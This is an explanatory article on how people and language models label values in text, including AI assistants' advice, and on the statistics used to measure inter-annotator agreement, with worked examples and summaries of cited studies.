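# How reliably people and language models label value-laden choices in text

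## What annotators are asked to mark

Value annotation means marking where a text favours some values over others and naming those values. Researchers apply it to speeches, news articles and social media posts, and more recently to the replies of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The *annotator*, who assigns the labels, may be a person or a language model, the kind of system that also powers these assistants. Researchers usually use the labels to count something, such as how often an assistant favours independence over family duty, and the count can be no more accurate than the labels.

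It isn't always obvious exactly what the annotator should mark. In the reply below, constructed for illustration, an assistant is answering a user who has a better-paid job offer in another city. The user has said that their mother is ill and that their brother and sister live near her, and asks whether to take the job.

*Constructed reply:*

1. The new job pays about 30 per cent more than your current one, so you would be better off even with the higher rent.
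2. It would also open up more senior roles within a few years.
3. Your mother's illness makes the timing hard, and it is normal to feel torn.
4. Looking after a parent can take over your life, so it is important to keep healthy boundaries.
5. On balance I would accept the offer and plan regular visits home.

Sentence 4 is the easy case because it contains a *value expression*, a passage that states or conveys that something is good, important or worth pursuing, and an annotator can highlight the words. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) defines value expression in social media posts as the extent to which a post expresses attributes associated with a value, which makes it a matter of degree. What a passage expresses still depends partly on the reader. In the study, every annotator thought a post saying that not all disabilities are visible strongly expressed concern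 for all people and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be humble about what we conclude from a stranger's appearance, and others saw little humility in it.

An *implied value* is one that a text promotes without stating it, so the annotator has to infer it from order, proportion and the direction of the advice. Sentence 1 is mostly arithmetic and doesn't state that money matters. But a reply that discusses salary first, promotion second and the sick mother third promotes career success, and most readers would probably feel steered towards it.

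The lean in the constructed reply is realistic. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) took 5,728 dilemmas, including one about moving to a city or staying in a small town, from four advice forums on Reddit and had three language models pick an option in each. All three models favoured options tied to exploration and growth over options tied to benevolence and connection. The models returned only their choice, so every value in that result is implied. One of the three, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had earlier assigned a single core value to each option. Chen and colleagues concede that this is a simplification, since one option can serve several values.

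The simplification matters a good deal for advice about jobs and families. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separates what an AI adviser recommends from the values it gives as reasons. It opens with a parent choosing between a promotion and time with the children. An adviser can recommend keeping the family time because being present is how one cares for children, or because turning this job down leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later. It can also recommend the promotion because the extra money is how the parent will care for the children in the long run. Sentence 5 of the constructed reply has the same ambiguity. If it had added that the higher salary could pay for a nurse, the recommendation would have been the same but the value behind it would have been different. The difference matters to users too. When 121 participants chose which adviser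 they would ask, they most often picked the one that reasoned from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured (40 per cent of selections).

The third thing an annotator might mark is a *value-laden choice*, a point in a text where another reasonable writer could have weighed values differently. People who worry about assistants' advice tend to have these choices in mind. Sentence 5 is one, and so is the decision to start with the salary. Annotators can mark a value expression from the passage alone, but to mark a value-laden choice they also need some idea of the other replies the assistant could have given.

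In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Pickering and colleagues (2025) show that text can reflect a value-laden choice without containing any value words. They gave 30 everyday tasks to 100 people in the United States and to six language models, running each model 100 times per task. One task was to calculate a restaurant bill including the tip. GPT-3.5 regularly tipped less than 10 per cent, while the people and Google's Gemini averaged nearly 20. In another, three-quarters of the people paid 11 per cent more to buy a fruit basket at a farmers' market instead of a chain store, which most of the models rarely did. All six models differed significantly from the people on 21 of the 30 tasks. These models are old and the particular gaps may have closed, but an annotator still couldn't detect such a choice from a single bill total,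 only by comparing many answers. Even that comparison doesn't identify the value behind the choice. The researchers decided in advance which value each task was likely to bring out, but a shopper at the farmers' market may care about local growers or may just think the fruit tastes better.

The hardest choice to mark in the constructed reply is its omission of the brother and sister. If they could take on part of the care, the job and the mother's needs would conflict less, and the advice about boundaries would be much less relevant. An annotator has no words to highlight, but could attach a note to the whole reply or to sentence 4, where the siblings might have been mentioned. Either way, the annotator would need to have read the user's message and imagined a different, perhaps better, answer. The reply also omits many other things, such as income tax and the weather in the new city. Only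 the word "reasonable" in the definition separates these from the siblings, so annotators must use a lot of their own judgement to decide which omissions to mark.

### The lists of values

Annotators choose a label for each thing they mark from a list of values called a *value framework*. The most widely cited one comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who in 1992 set out to find basic values that people recognise in every society and arrived at ten. He defined a value as a goal that holds across situations, varies in importance, and serves as a guiding principle for a person or group. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided the ten values into nineteen and tested the longer list on 6,059 people in ten countries.

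| Basic value (1992) | Goal | Refined values (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (public image) |
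| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Personal; societal |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Tradition; humility |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

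The values form a circle, so universalism in the bottom row is next to self-direction in the top row. Neighbouring values are compatible because one action can serve both, while values across the circle tend to conflict. Defying authority, for example, serves self-direction and stimulation but goes against conformity. The circle has four groups, with openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) opposite conservation (security, tradition, conformity), and self-enhancement (achievement, power) opposite self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz and colleagues caution that distances around the circle may be unequal, so the values drawn exactly opposite each other are not always the ones that conflict most.

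They also insist that the circle is continuous, like a colour wheel, and Schwartz called his own division of it "arbitrary" from the start. An annotator still has to choose between separate categories. Achievement and power are close together on the circle, while achievement and benevolence are nearly as far apart as the theory allows, but a simple count of matches treats both pairs as the same disagreement between annotators. The user's dilemma is roughly between achievement and benevolence. "Healthy boundaries" has no obvious place on the circle. One could argue for self-direction in action, which means freedom to determine what one does, or for personal security.

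Moral foundations theory starts from moral judgement instead of personal goals. Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*, hold that evolution gave people a first draft of morality, which each culture then edits. They compare the foundations to taste receptors: the tongue has only a few, and the world's cuisines all have to please them. They list five foundations, each with a virtue and a corresponding vice, and Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, give a short sample post for each:

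- *Care/harm*: heartbreak at seeing children separated from their families at a border.
- *Fairness/cheating*: a demand for equal access to healthcare, whatever one's income.
- *Loyalty/betrayal*: a call to stand with the troops.
- *Authority/subversion*: an appeal to respect one's elders.
- *Sanctity/degradation*: a defence of marriage as sacred.

Graham and colleagues called these five the best candidates and expected the list to change, and in 2023 a team led by Mohammad Atari split fairness into equality and proportionality. The theory describes what people moralise about, not what is right.

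*ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) describes Schwartz's values as abstract goals that reach well beyond morality, and the foundations as intuitions that typically respond to a perceived moral violation. An annotator using the five foundations would probably leave sentences 1 and 2 blank, since none of the five covers pay or promotion. Researchers can also build the list of labels from the texts themselves. The 3,307 labels in *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) were drawn from conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and include "healthy boundaries".

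### From codebook to consensus label

A *codebook* is the set of written instructions for when to apply each value name in a framework. Scharfbillig and colleagues used a detailed one to label news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. Their 66 annotators all had research experience with values. They highlighted a span of text, gave it one or more of the nineteen refined values, and recorded whether the text presented the value as attained or constrained, or left this undecided. The same policy, for example, can be presented as securing freedom or as threatening safety. Before starting, the annotators practised on increasingly difficult flashcards and all labelled the same speech by Ursula von der Leyen. When several readings were possible, the instructions were to put explicit content ahead of implied meaning and to look for the dominant value.

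Under that rule, an annotator would mark sentence 4 of the constructed reply first and treat the salary-first ordering as secondary at best. The omission of the siblings would go unrecorded because there is no text to mark. Even where there was text, the project treated whatever annotators left unmarked as agreed to contain no value. This approach seems sensible for political news, where the researchers wanted to know which values the articles express, but for advice it would discard much of what a user might want to know.

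At the other extreme, Skorski and Landowska gave their *language-model annotators* (language models prompted to assign labels) a few lines of instructions. For each foundation, the model marks true if the text expresses moral values from it, and false otherwise. The model does not highlight spans and is given no rule for implied meaning. It relies on its training for whatever the instructions leave open.

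Annotators will disagree under either kind of codebook, and most projects then combine their labels into one *consensus label*, which later work often treats as the correct answer. The same annotations can produce different consensus labels, depending on the rule used to combine them. Suppose five people label sentence 4 and two of them mark self-direction. The sentence counts as expressing self-direction under an inclusive rule, where one mark is enough, but not under a majority rule. Skorski and Landowska use a statistical model that estimates each annotator's reliability from the whole collection and weights the votes accordingly, so the result depends on which two people marked it. Scharfbillig and colleagues send such cases to an expert curator, who can choose a label, redraw the span or discard the annotation.

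### Reliability and validity

Labels are *reliable* to the extent that annotators working separately give the same labels to the same text, which *inter-annotator agreement* measures. Even labels that people apply consistently can lack *validity*, meaning that they fail to capture what they are meant to capture.

Agreement is necessary because if one annotator files "healthy boundaries" under self-direction and another files it under security, at most one of them is marking the value that the codebook defines, and a count based on either would change with the choice of annotator. (This assumes that each sentence has one right label, which Epstein and colleagues dispute for values.) But annotators can easily be made to agree on a wrong label. If a codebook told them to mark achievement wherever a sentence mentions pay, nearly everyone would agree on sentence 1. They would agree just as well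 on a sentence telling the user to ask for unpaid leave to stay with their mother, where that label would be close to the opposite of the truth.

Skorski and Landowska reproduce a Reddit-style comment that asks whether the French president, Emmanuel Macron, should get rid of "the Algerian dictator" and complains that France did little for the uprisings of 2010 to 2012. No human annotator marked any moral content in it, but Claude Sonnet 4 marked care, fairness and authority, and they count the comment as a human miss. An independent expert agreed with the models on most of the posts where they had found much more moral content than people had. One expert's verdict on selected posts is weak evidence about whether people or models read better, but it is enough to show that unanimity among annotators does not settle whether a post has moral content.

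Validity needs separate evidence. One source is theory. Scharfbillig and colleagues chose expert annotators, reasoning that their judgements stay closer to what Schwartz's values mean, even though earlier research they cite found that experts agree with each other only modestly more than non-experts do. Schwartz's circle also allows a check, since labels that track the nineteen values should reproduce its pattern of neighbours and opposites. Park and colleagues used a more direct test. They had a language model write advice in which each reply argued for a set recommendation from a set value, then asked 42 people who had not seen the intended labels to identify both. They required the annotators to identify each correctly at least 85 per cent of the time. This test has a known answer to check against, which ordinary text lacks, but its replies argue from a single value throughout, unlike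 the constructed reply and most advice.

For omissions, even this test is hard to set up, and high agreement can be misleading. If a hundred annotators label the constructed reply using a codebook for highlighting words, they will all agree that there is nothing to mark about the brother and sister, because an omission leaves no words to highlight.

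## How agreement between annotators is computed

Most sentences in most texts have nothing to mark, and two annotators who both leave a sentence unmarked count as agreeing on it. Two people who leave the same 90 per cent of sentences unmarked and disagree about all the others therefore still have 90 per cent agreement. The statistics for inter-annotator agreement differ mainly in how much these shared blanks raise the score.

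### Five coefficients on one example

Suppose Ana and Ben each read the same 1,000 sentences from an assistant's replies and flag the ones that contain a value-laden choice. Each flags 50 sentences, and they have 25 in common.

| | Ben flags | Ben does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana flags | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Ana does not flag | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Percent agreement*, *P*, is the share of items on which the two annotators' labels match. Here, *P* = (25 + 925) / 1,000 = 0.95. *P* does not correct for matches that occur by chance, and 925 of the 950 matches are sentences that neither annotator flagged.

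The usual remedy is to subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce and rescale what remains:

coefficient = (*P* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

*C* is the expected chance agreement. The numerator is the agreement that the annotators achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Nobody observes *C*, so each coefficient estimates it using a different assumption about how annotators would behave if they were guessing.

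*Cohen's kappa* (κ), from 1960, calculates chance agreement, *C*, as if each annotator flagged sentences at random at their own usual rate. If Ana flags a share *p*₁ of the sentences and Ben a share *p*₂, then *C* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). In the example, *C* is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.47.

*Krippendorff's alpha* (α) starts from disagreement:

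α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average distance between the labels that different annotators gave to the same item. *D*ₑ is the average distance between two labels drawn at random from all the labels assigned. For yes/no labels the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, so *D*ₒ is 50 / 1,000 = 0.05. Of the 2,000 labels, 100 are flags, so a random pair mismatches with probability 2 × 100 × 1,900 / (2,000 × 1,999), or about 0.095. Alpha is therefore 0.47 as well. Alpha pools the annotators' label frequencies while kappa keeps them separate, but the results match to three decimals here because Ana and Ben flag equally often. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures for language research, isn't quite right to treat the two measures as equivalent whenever there are two annotators and no missing labels.

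*Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa*, or PABAK, assumes that a guessing annotator picks either of two labels with equal probability, however often they actually use each one. *C* is then 1/2, and the formula simplifies to 2*P* − 1 = 0.90. With *k* labels, *C* is 1/*k*, which gives an older coefficient called Bennett's *S*. Adding labels that nobody uses therefore raises the score. At 60 per cent agreement, *S* is 0.20 for two labels and 0.58 for Schwartz's nineteen values.

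Kilem Gwet's *AC1* is based on the assumptions that annotators guess only on hard items and that lopsided labels mean few items were hard. If *p* is the average share of items that the annotators flag, *C* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.5. (With *Q* labels, *C* is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the labels, divided by *Q* − 1.) In the example, *C* is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and AC1 is (0.95 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.94.

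It also helps to compute *agreement on the flagged class*, which leaves out the items that neither annotator flagged. It is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags from both annotators. With 25 shared flags and 50 flags from each annotator, that is 2 × 25 / (50 + 50) = 0.50. Language researchers call this the F1 score and compute it by treating one annotator's flags as correct and the other's as predictions.

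The next table adds two variations. In one, Ana and Ben each flag 500 sentences and still disagree on 50. In the other, each flags 50 sentences at random.

| | Each flags 50 | Each flags 500 | Each flags 50 by lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.905 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
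| Agreement on the flagged class | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The last column is a reason not to use AC1 or PABAK for a rare label, because two people who never read the text would reach an AC1 of 0.90.

### Missing labels, ranked scales and larger teams

Annotation projects often have a dozen annotators who each label part of the material, and some projects use a scale instead of a yes/no label. Several of the coefficients, in their basic form, can't be used on such data.

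| | Missing labels | Ranked scales | More than two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | No | No | Pair by pair |
| Cohen's kappa | No | In its weighted form | No; Fleiss's kappa is the usual substitute |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PABAK | No | No | As Bennett's *S* |
| Gwet's AC1 | Yes | As AC2 | Yes |

Fleiss's kappa needs the same number of labels on every item, so it is unsuitable when annotators skip some. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With the commonly used quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the difference, so on a scale from 0 to 3 a one-point difference gets a ninth of the penalty of a three-point difference. Alpha can do the same with a different distance function. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) recommends alpha for this versatility, but warns that it is harder to implement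 and interpret, and that its confidence intervals are harder to compute.

### Why rare labels lower kappa

Ana and Ben disagree on 50 sentences both when the label is rare and when it is common, but they would disagree less by chance when it is rare. Two people who each flag 50 of 1,000 sentences at random will disagree on about 95 of them. If each flags 500 at random, they will disagree on about 500. Kappa is one minus the ratio of actual to chance disagreement, so it is 1 − 50/95 = 0.47 for the rare label and 1 − 50/500 = 0.90 for the common one.

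Kappa can be low even when annotators agree on most items, if one label is much more common than the other. Critics call this the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa for pairs of equally skilled evaluators and finds that the effect becomes evident once prevalence passes 60 per cent, while AC1, another agreement coefficient, stays close to the observed agreement. The same thing happens when a label is rare, because "yes" and "no" are interchangeable in the calculation.

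Suppose each of two annotators catches 90 per cent of the true cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other sentences, and that their errors are independent. If half of the sentences are true cases, percent agreement is 0.82 and both kappa and AC1 are 0.64. If only 5 per cent are true cases, percent agreement is still 0.82, but kappa falls to 0.25 and AC1 rises to 0.76. As critics of kappa point out, the annotators are equally skilled in both cases. However, the share of their flags that are correct falls from nine in ten to about one in three, because the false alarms come from a far larger pool of sentences when true cases are rare.

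A statistic that falls in that situation is probably better for anyone who plans to count or read the flags, but AC1 rises. AC1 makes more sense where a correct "no" matters as much as a correct "yes", as in ruling out a diagnosis. The choice of coefficient still matters there. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, four pairs of clinicians assessed patients for schizoid personality disorder and agreed between 88 and 100 per cent of the time. Their kappas were 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1, and their AC1 values were 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1, so the two coefficients rank the second and third pairs in opposite orders.

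Kappa cannot measure agreement usefully when the correct label never varies. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes this problem in RewardBench, a collection of paired replies from which a language-model judge must pick the one known to be better. The standard software always lists the better reply first, so the correct answer is always "first". A judge's chance agreement then equals its actual agreement, and kappa is 0 for every judge, however good. After the researchers randomised the order, the same task gave kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

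### Kappa and AC1 on assistants' advice

*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) gives a real example of a rare label in assistant replies. It studies *goal displacement*, in which a reply comforts the user instead of helping. For instance, a user who has lost their job and asks what to do first might get reassurance but nothing about claiming unemployment benefit. The label requires a judgement about what a reply puts first, as value labels do, though it is not a value label itself. Ariel and Laban scored 4,134 replies from 18 models on a scale from 0 to 3 for how far comfort had replaced substance, and treated an average of 2 or more as displacement.

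They report a weighted kappa of 0.756 for the four-point score and an AC1 of 0.896 for the yes/no version, but no kappa for the latter. It can be calculated from their appendix. Both authors gave a score of 2 or more to 7.2 per cent of the replies, and at least one did so for 15.5 per cent, so they disagreed on 8.3 per cent. Those figures reproduce the AC1 of 0.896 and imply a yes/no kappa of about 0.59. Agreement on the displaced replies alone is 0.63. Two people flagging replies at random at the same rates would have an AC1 of about 0.75.

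The study also offers some evidence that prevalence affects kappa. Ariel and Laban chose a subset of 191 replies with roughly equal numbers of displaced and non-displaced ones. Their weighted kappa was 0.824 on that subset and 0.756 on the full set, and they attribute the difference to the balance of cases. Elsewhere in the study, two raters gave identical scores to 72 of 80 replies on each of four scales, but the weighted kappas ranged from 0.31 to 0.69 because weighted kappa also depends on how the scores were spread and how far apart the eight disagreements on each scale were.

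Two language-model judges, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, also scored the full set. Their weighted kappas with the human average were 0.80 and 0.82 on whether a reply dealt with the hard constraints in the user's situation, but 0.64 and 0.57 on displacement, which the benchmark is designed to measure. Two outside raters who scored the 191 replies agreed well with the authors on displacement (0.82) but much less with the average of the two judges (0.49). Ariel and Laban therefore use the judges only for screening. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

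### The 38.6-point gap on MT-Bench

Norman and colleagues report a far larger gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement. They had 21 models judge 2,391 pairs of replies from MT-Bench, a benchmark for which human experts had already picked the better reply or declared a tie. Exact match, the share of verdicts that matched the expert's, ranged from 0.79 to 0.85, while kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. On average, exact match exceeded kappa by 38.6 percentage points.

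Chance agreement explains only part of the gap between exact match and kappa that Norman and colleagues report, though they attribute all of it to chance. They describe the three verdicts as balanced, which makes chance agreement about one third. A judge with an exact match of 0.85 would then have a kappa of 0.78, but they found about 0.48. Ties probably explain the rest. Norman and colleagues compute exact match only on pairs for which the expert picked a winner, but they appear to compute kappa on all pairs. Naming a winner where the expert saw a tie would therefore lower a judge's kappa without changing its exact match. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap is only 10.2 points, close to what chance correction predicts for two balanced labels.

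The figure of 38.6 mixes two effects and shouldn't be quoted as the size of either. Their advice to lead with a chance-corrected number is still sound. In their MT-Bench results, alpha is lower than kappa for every judge, by 0.02 at most.

They also found that Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, reached an alpha of 0.992 across repeated runs, yet changed its verdict on 19 per cent of the pairs when the two replies swapped places. Some researchers check a judge by computing alpha across runs in this way, but this measures the judge's stability, which will be very high if it has a fixed habit of preferring one position.

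### Several labels on one item

The example of Ana and Ben involves a single yes/no label, but value annotation is rarely that simple. Scharfbillig and colleagues let annotators attach several of Schwartz's nineteen values to one passage. Suppose Ana labels the sentence about healthy boundaries with self-direction, and Ben labels it with self-direction and security. Their labels partly overlap, so it seems too harsh to count them as a mismatch and too generous to count them as a match.

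One solution is to give alpha a distance between sets of labels. The best known is MASI, short for "measuring agreement on set-valued items", which Rebecca Passonneau proposed in 2006:

distance = 1 − *J* × *M*

*J* is the number of labels the two sets share divided by the number of different labels across both. *M* is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other, and 0 if they have nothing in common. For Ana and Ben, *J* is 1/2 and *M* is 2/3, so the distance is 2/3. If Ana had added benevolence, *J* and *M* would both be 1/3 and the distance would be 8/9. MASI is fairly strict about partial overlap and more lenient when one annotator has marked only some of the other's labels.

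MASI does not account for what the labels mean, so the distance between two neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle is the same as between two opposite ones. A researcher could base the distance on the circle instead, but the values may be unevenly spaced, so the researcher would have to choose the distances, and that choice would partly determine alpha.

Researchers can instead compute a coefficient for each value separately, which turns most values into rare labels. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* pools the separate results by adding up *P* − *C* (observed agreement minus chance agreement) over all labels and dividing by the sum of 1 − *C*. It advises researchers to check each label's kappa as well, because the pooled value can hide a low one.

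### Highlighted passages with different boundaries

Kappa needs a fixed list of items, which doesn't exist when annotators can highlight any words they like. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) rules out kappa for this reason. Suppose Ana highlights "it is important to keep healthy boundaries" in sentence 4 of the constructed reply, and Ben highlights the entire sentence. If only identical spans count as agreement, they don't agree at all. If we compare the words they marked, Ben's 17 include all seven of Ana's, and the F1 score is 2 × 7 / (7 + 17) = 0.58. If we compare the sentences they marked, they agree perfectly.

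F1 doesn't use the blanks, so it avoids the problem of the missing list, and leaving them out loses less information than one might expect. If Ana and Ben's 925 shared blanks grew to 100,000 while their flags stayed the same, kappa would rise only from 0.47 to 0.50, which matches their F1, or agreement on the flagged class.

*Krippendorff's alpha for unitising* also corrects for chance. It treats the text as one continuous line and measures agreement along its length. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) applies it to ten court cases that two annotators marked independently. For each label, every character inside a span counts as positive and every other character as background, so long spans weigh more than short ones. Counting characters instead of spans can also raise the measured agreement. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) computed agreement both ways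 on the same annotations and found somewhat higher agreement with characters, because all the unmarked characters count.

The *gamma measure* (γ) works with whole spans. It pairs up the annotators' spans, adds up how far each pair differs in position and in label, and searches for the pairing with the smallest total difference, or disorder. *Seshat* (2020), a tool for managing speech annotation, gives the formula:

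γ = 1 − δ / δₑ

Here δ is the disorder of the best pairing and δₑ is the disorder expected by chance. Near misses get partial credit, and a span that only one annotator marked adds to the disorder. But gamma is undefined when one annotator marks nothing in a text, so *LLMs as Span Annotators* leaves those texts out of gamma and covers them with a separate score. This is a serious drawback for value-laden choices, because gamma then omits clear disagreements, such as a reply in which Ana marks a slanted recommendation and Ben marks nothing.

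### Sentence, span or whole reply

The choice of unit also changes how rare the label is, which changes the allowance for chance in every coefficient except PABAK, where it is fixed. Suppose the 1,000 sentences come from 200 replies of five sentences each, like the constructed reply, and neither annotator flags more than one sentence in a reply. Ana and Ben flag the same sentence in 25 replies. In another 15, they flag different sentences: Ana flags the recommendation and Ben flags the remark about boundaries. Each also flags a sentence in ten replies where the other flags nothing. In ten of the 25 sentences they both flag, they highlight exactly the same words.

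| Unit | Number of items | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on the flagged class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span | No fixed list | – | – | – | 0.20 |
| Sentence | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Whole reply | 200 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Computing agreement from the same marks by reply instead of by sentence lowers percent agreement and raises kappa. The label is now on a quarter of the items instead of a twentieth, and the 15 replies in which Ana and Ben objected to different things count as agreement.

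A broader codebook could push prevalence to the other extreme, because almost any reply that gives advice contains at least one value-laden choice. If Ana and Ben each flagged 190 of the 200 replies, with 185 flagged by both, percent agreement would be 0.95 but kappa would again be 0.47, because replies without a value-laden choice would now be rare.

Which unit to use depends on the purpose. Labeling whole replies is enough to estimate how many replies steer the user. Whole replies are also the only one of the three units where annotators have an obvious way to mark an omission, such as the brother and sister missing from the constructed reply. Showing a user where the steering happens requires labeling sentences or spans, and a kappa of 0.73 for whole replies would be very weak evidence of how well annotators can do that.

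### Cut-offs

Researchers often use a standard scale to describe how strong the agreement is. On the most popular one, published by Landis and Koch in 1977, a coefficient up to 0.20 means slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Krippendorff is stricter and asks for an alpha of at least 0.80, accepting only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. All of these cutoffs are conventions. As *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, Landis and Koch acknowledged that their divisions were arbitrary, though they still recommended them as a guideline.

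The worked example shows why a fixed scale is risky. Ana and Ben match on 95 per cent of the sentences in both versions, but their agreement is "moderate" when the label is rare and "almost perfect" when it is common. With AC1, their agreement would be "almost perfect" in both versions, and also when they draw lots. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* says it is inappropriate to apply the Landis and Koch bands to AC1. Ariel and Laban set a kappa target of 0.70. Their four-point displacement score meets it at 0.756, but the yes/no version, on which their displacement rates depend, would miss it at about 0.59.

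There is no accepted scale for interpreting scores of agreement on spans. *From Multiple-Choice to Extractive QA* (2024) treats a gamma of 0.81 among three annotators as a sign that its guidelines are reliable, but James notes that such scores depend heavily on how the task is set up and are more useful for comparisons than as absolute values. James also cites work that proposes judging agreement on subjective tasks against a benchmark from repeating the annotation, instead of universal cut-offs. That seems to suit values better, because nobody knows in advance how closely careful people can agree on them.

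A coefficient reported alone also doesn't show how uncertain it is. For the rare label, the 95 per cent confidence interval around Ana and Ben's kappa of 0.47 runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.60, even with 1,000 sentences, because only 75 of them were flagged by either annotator. For the common label, it runs from about 0.87 to 0.93. The easiest safeguard is to publish the four counts in the table of who flagged what, which for the rare label are 25, 25, 25 and 925. A reader can use them to calculate every coefficient for yes/no labels described here, and can usually start correcting a count for annotator error, which no coefficient allows on its own.

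## How well people agree on values in text

People who label values in text agree more than chance would predict, but usually not by a wide margin. The evidence comes from social media posts, political writing and short arguments. None of the main studies used replies from an AI assistant.

Three of the studies use versions of Schwartz's list. Epstein and colleagues asked members of the public to rate posts, and Scharfbillig and colleagues had values researchers highlight passages in news articles and party manifestos. For *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2024), Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues paid online crowdworkers to say which values lie behind an argument. For moral foundations, Skorski and Landowska computed agreement on three collections that other teams had labelled, shown in the last three rows.

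| Text | Annotators | Task | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on X (Epstein and colleagues) | 1,079 members of the public, brief training and a test | Rate a post from 0 to 6 on 19 values | Rank correlation between two people | 0.20 |
| News and manifestos (Scharfbillig and colleagues) | 66 researchers, long codebook and practice | Highlight passages and choose from 19 values | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.49 |
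| Arguments (Mirzakhmedova and colleagues) | 13 selected crowdworkers | Answer yes or no for 54 values | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.41 |
| Tweets | 23 trained annotators | Label a tweet with five foundations | PABAK | 0.52 to 0.71 |
| Reddit comments | 6 trained annotators | Label a comment with five foundations | PABAK | 0.64 to 0.83 |
| News segments | 654 crowdworkers | Label a segment with five foundations | PABAK | 0.33 to 0.44 |

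The Reddit annotators score far higher in the last column than the crowdworkers who labelled arguments, mostly because the two studies used different statistics, so the figures cannot be ranked against each other. An earlier version of the argument paper, by Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) under the same title, lists how often each value occurs, and the frequencies add up to about four of the 54 values per argument. If the crowdworkers said yes about that often, an alpha of 0.41 means that two of them gave the same answer to roughly 92 per cent of the questions. Their PABAK would then be about 0.84, higher than for any foundation in the Reddit comments.

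### Ordinary readers and ordinary posts

Epstein and colleagues collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans and removed those that were incomprehensible or obscene. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick posts that seemed to express each of the nineteen values, so the final 5,211 posts probably express values more often than posts in a real feed do.

The raters first practised on four invented posts with obvious values and had to answer correctly before continuing. They then took a test on four more posts, each of which clearly did or did not express a particular value, and needed at least two correct answers to pass. Someone answering yes or no at random would pass about two times in three, so the test was lenient. Each person then rated 30 posts, which took about an hour, and a typical post received ratings from six people. To save time, raters began with broad groups of values and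 opened only the groups they thought the post expressed.

Epstein and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two people ranked the nineteen values for a post. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation averaged 0.201 between two people. It was 0.260 between one person and the average of everyone else who rated the post, and tended to be higher when that average included more people.

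They describe the measure as "a rigorous lower bound" on real agreement, for three reasons. Most ratings are 0, so raising one value by one point can move it past many others in the ranking. If two people rate every value 0, the correlation is undefined, so the calculation leaves out some pairs who agree perfectly. And if two people each see one faint value, but different ones, the correlation is about −0.05 even though 17 of their 19 ratings match.

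These are good reasons not to read 0.201 as near-total disagreement, but calling it a "lower bound" is too strong. The correlation is undefined whenever either person gives all zeros, so the calculation also leaves out pairs in which one person sees no values and the other sees many. The 17 matching ratings are for values that both people rated zero, and two people who see different values in a post still disagree about it. The correlation also ignores strength, so if both people mark only humility, one with a 1 and the other with a 6, their correlation is perfect. The figures are more useful for comparing one set of raters with another, which is how the researchers recommend using them.

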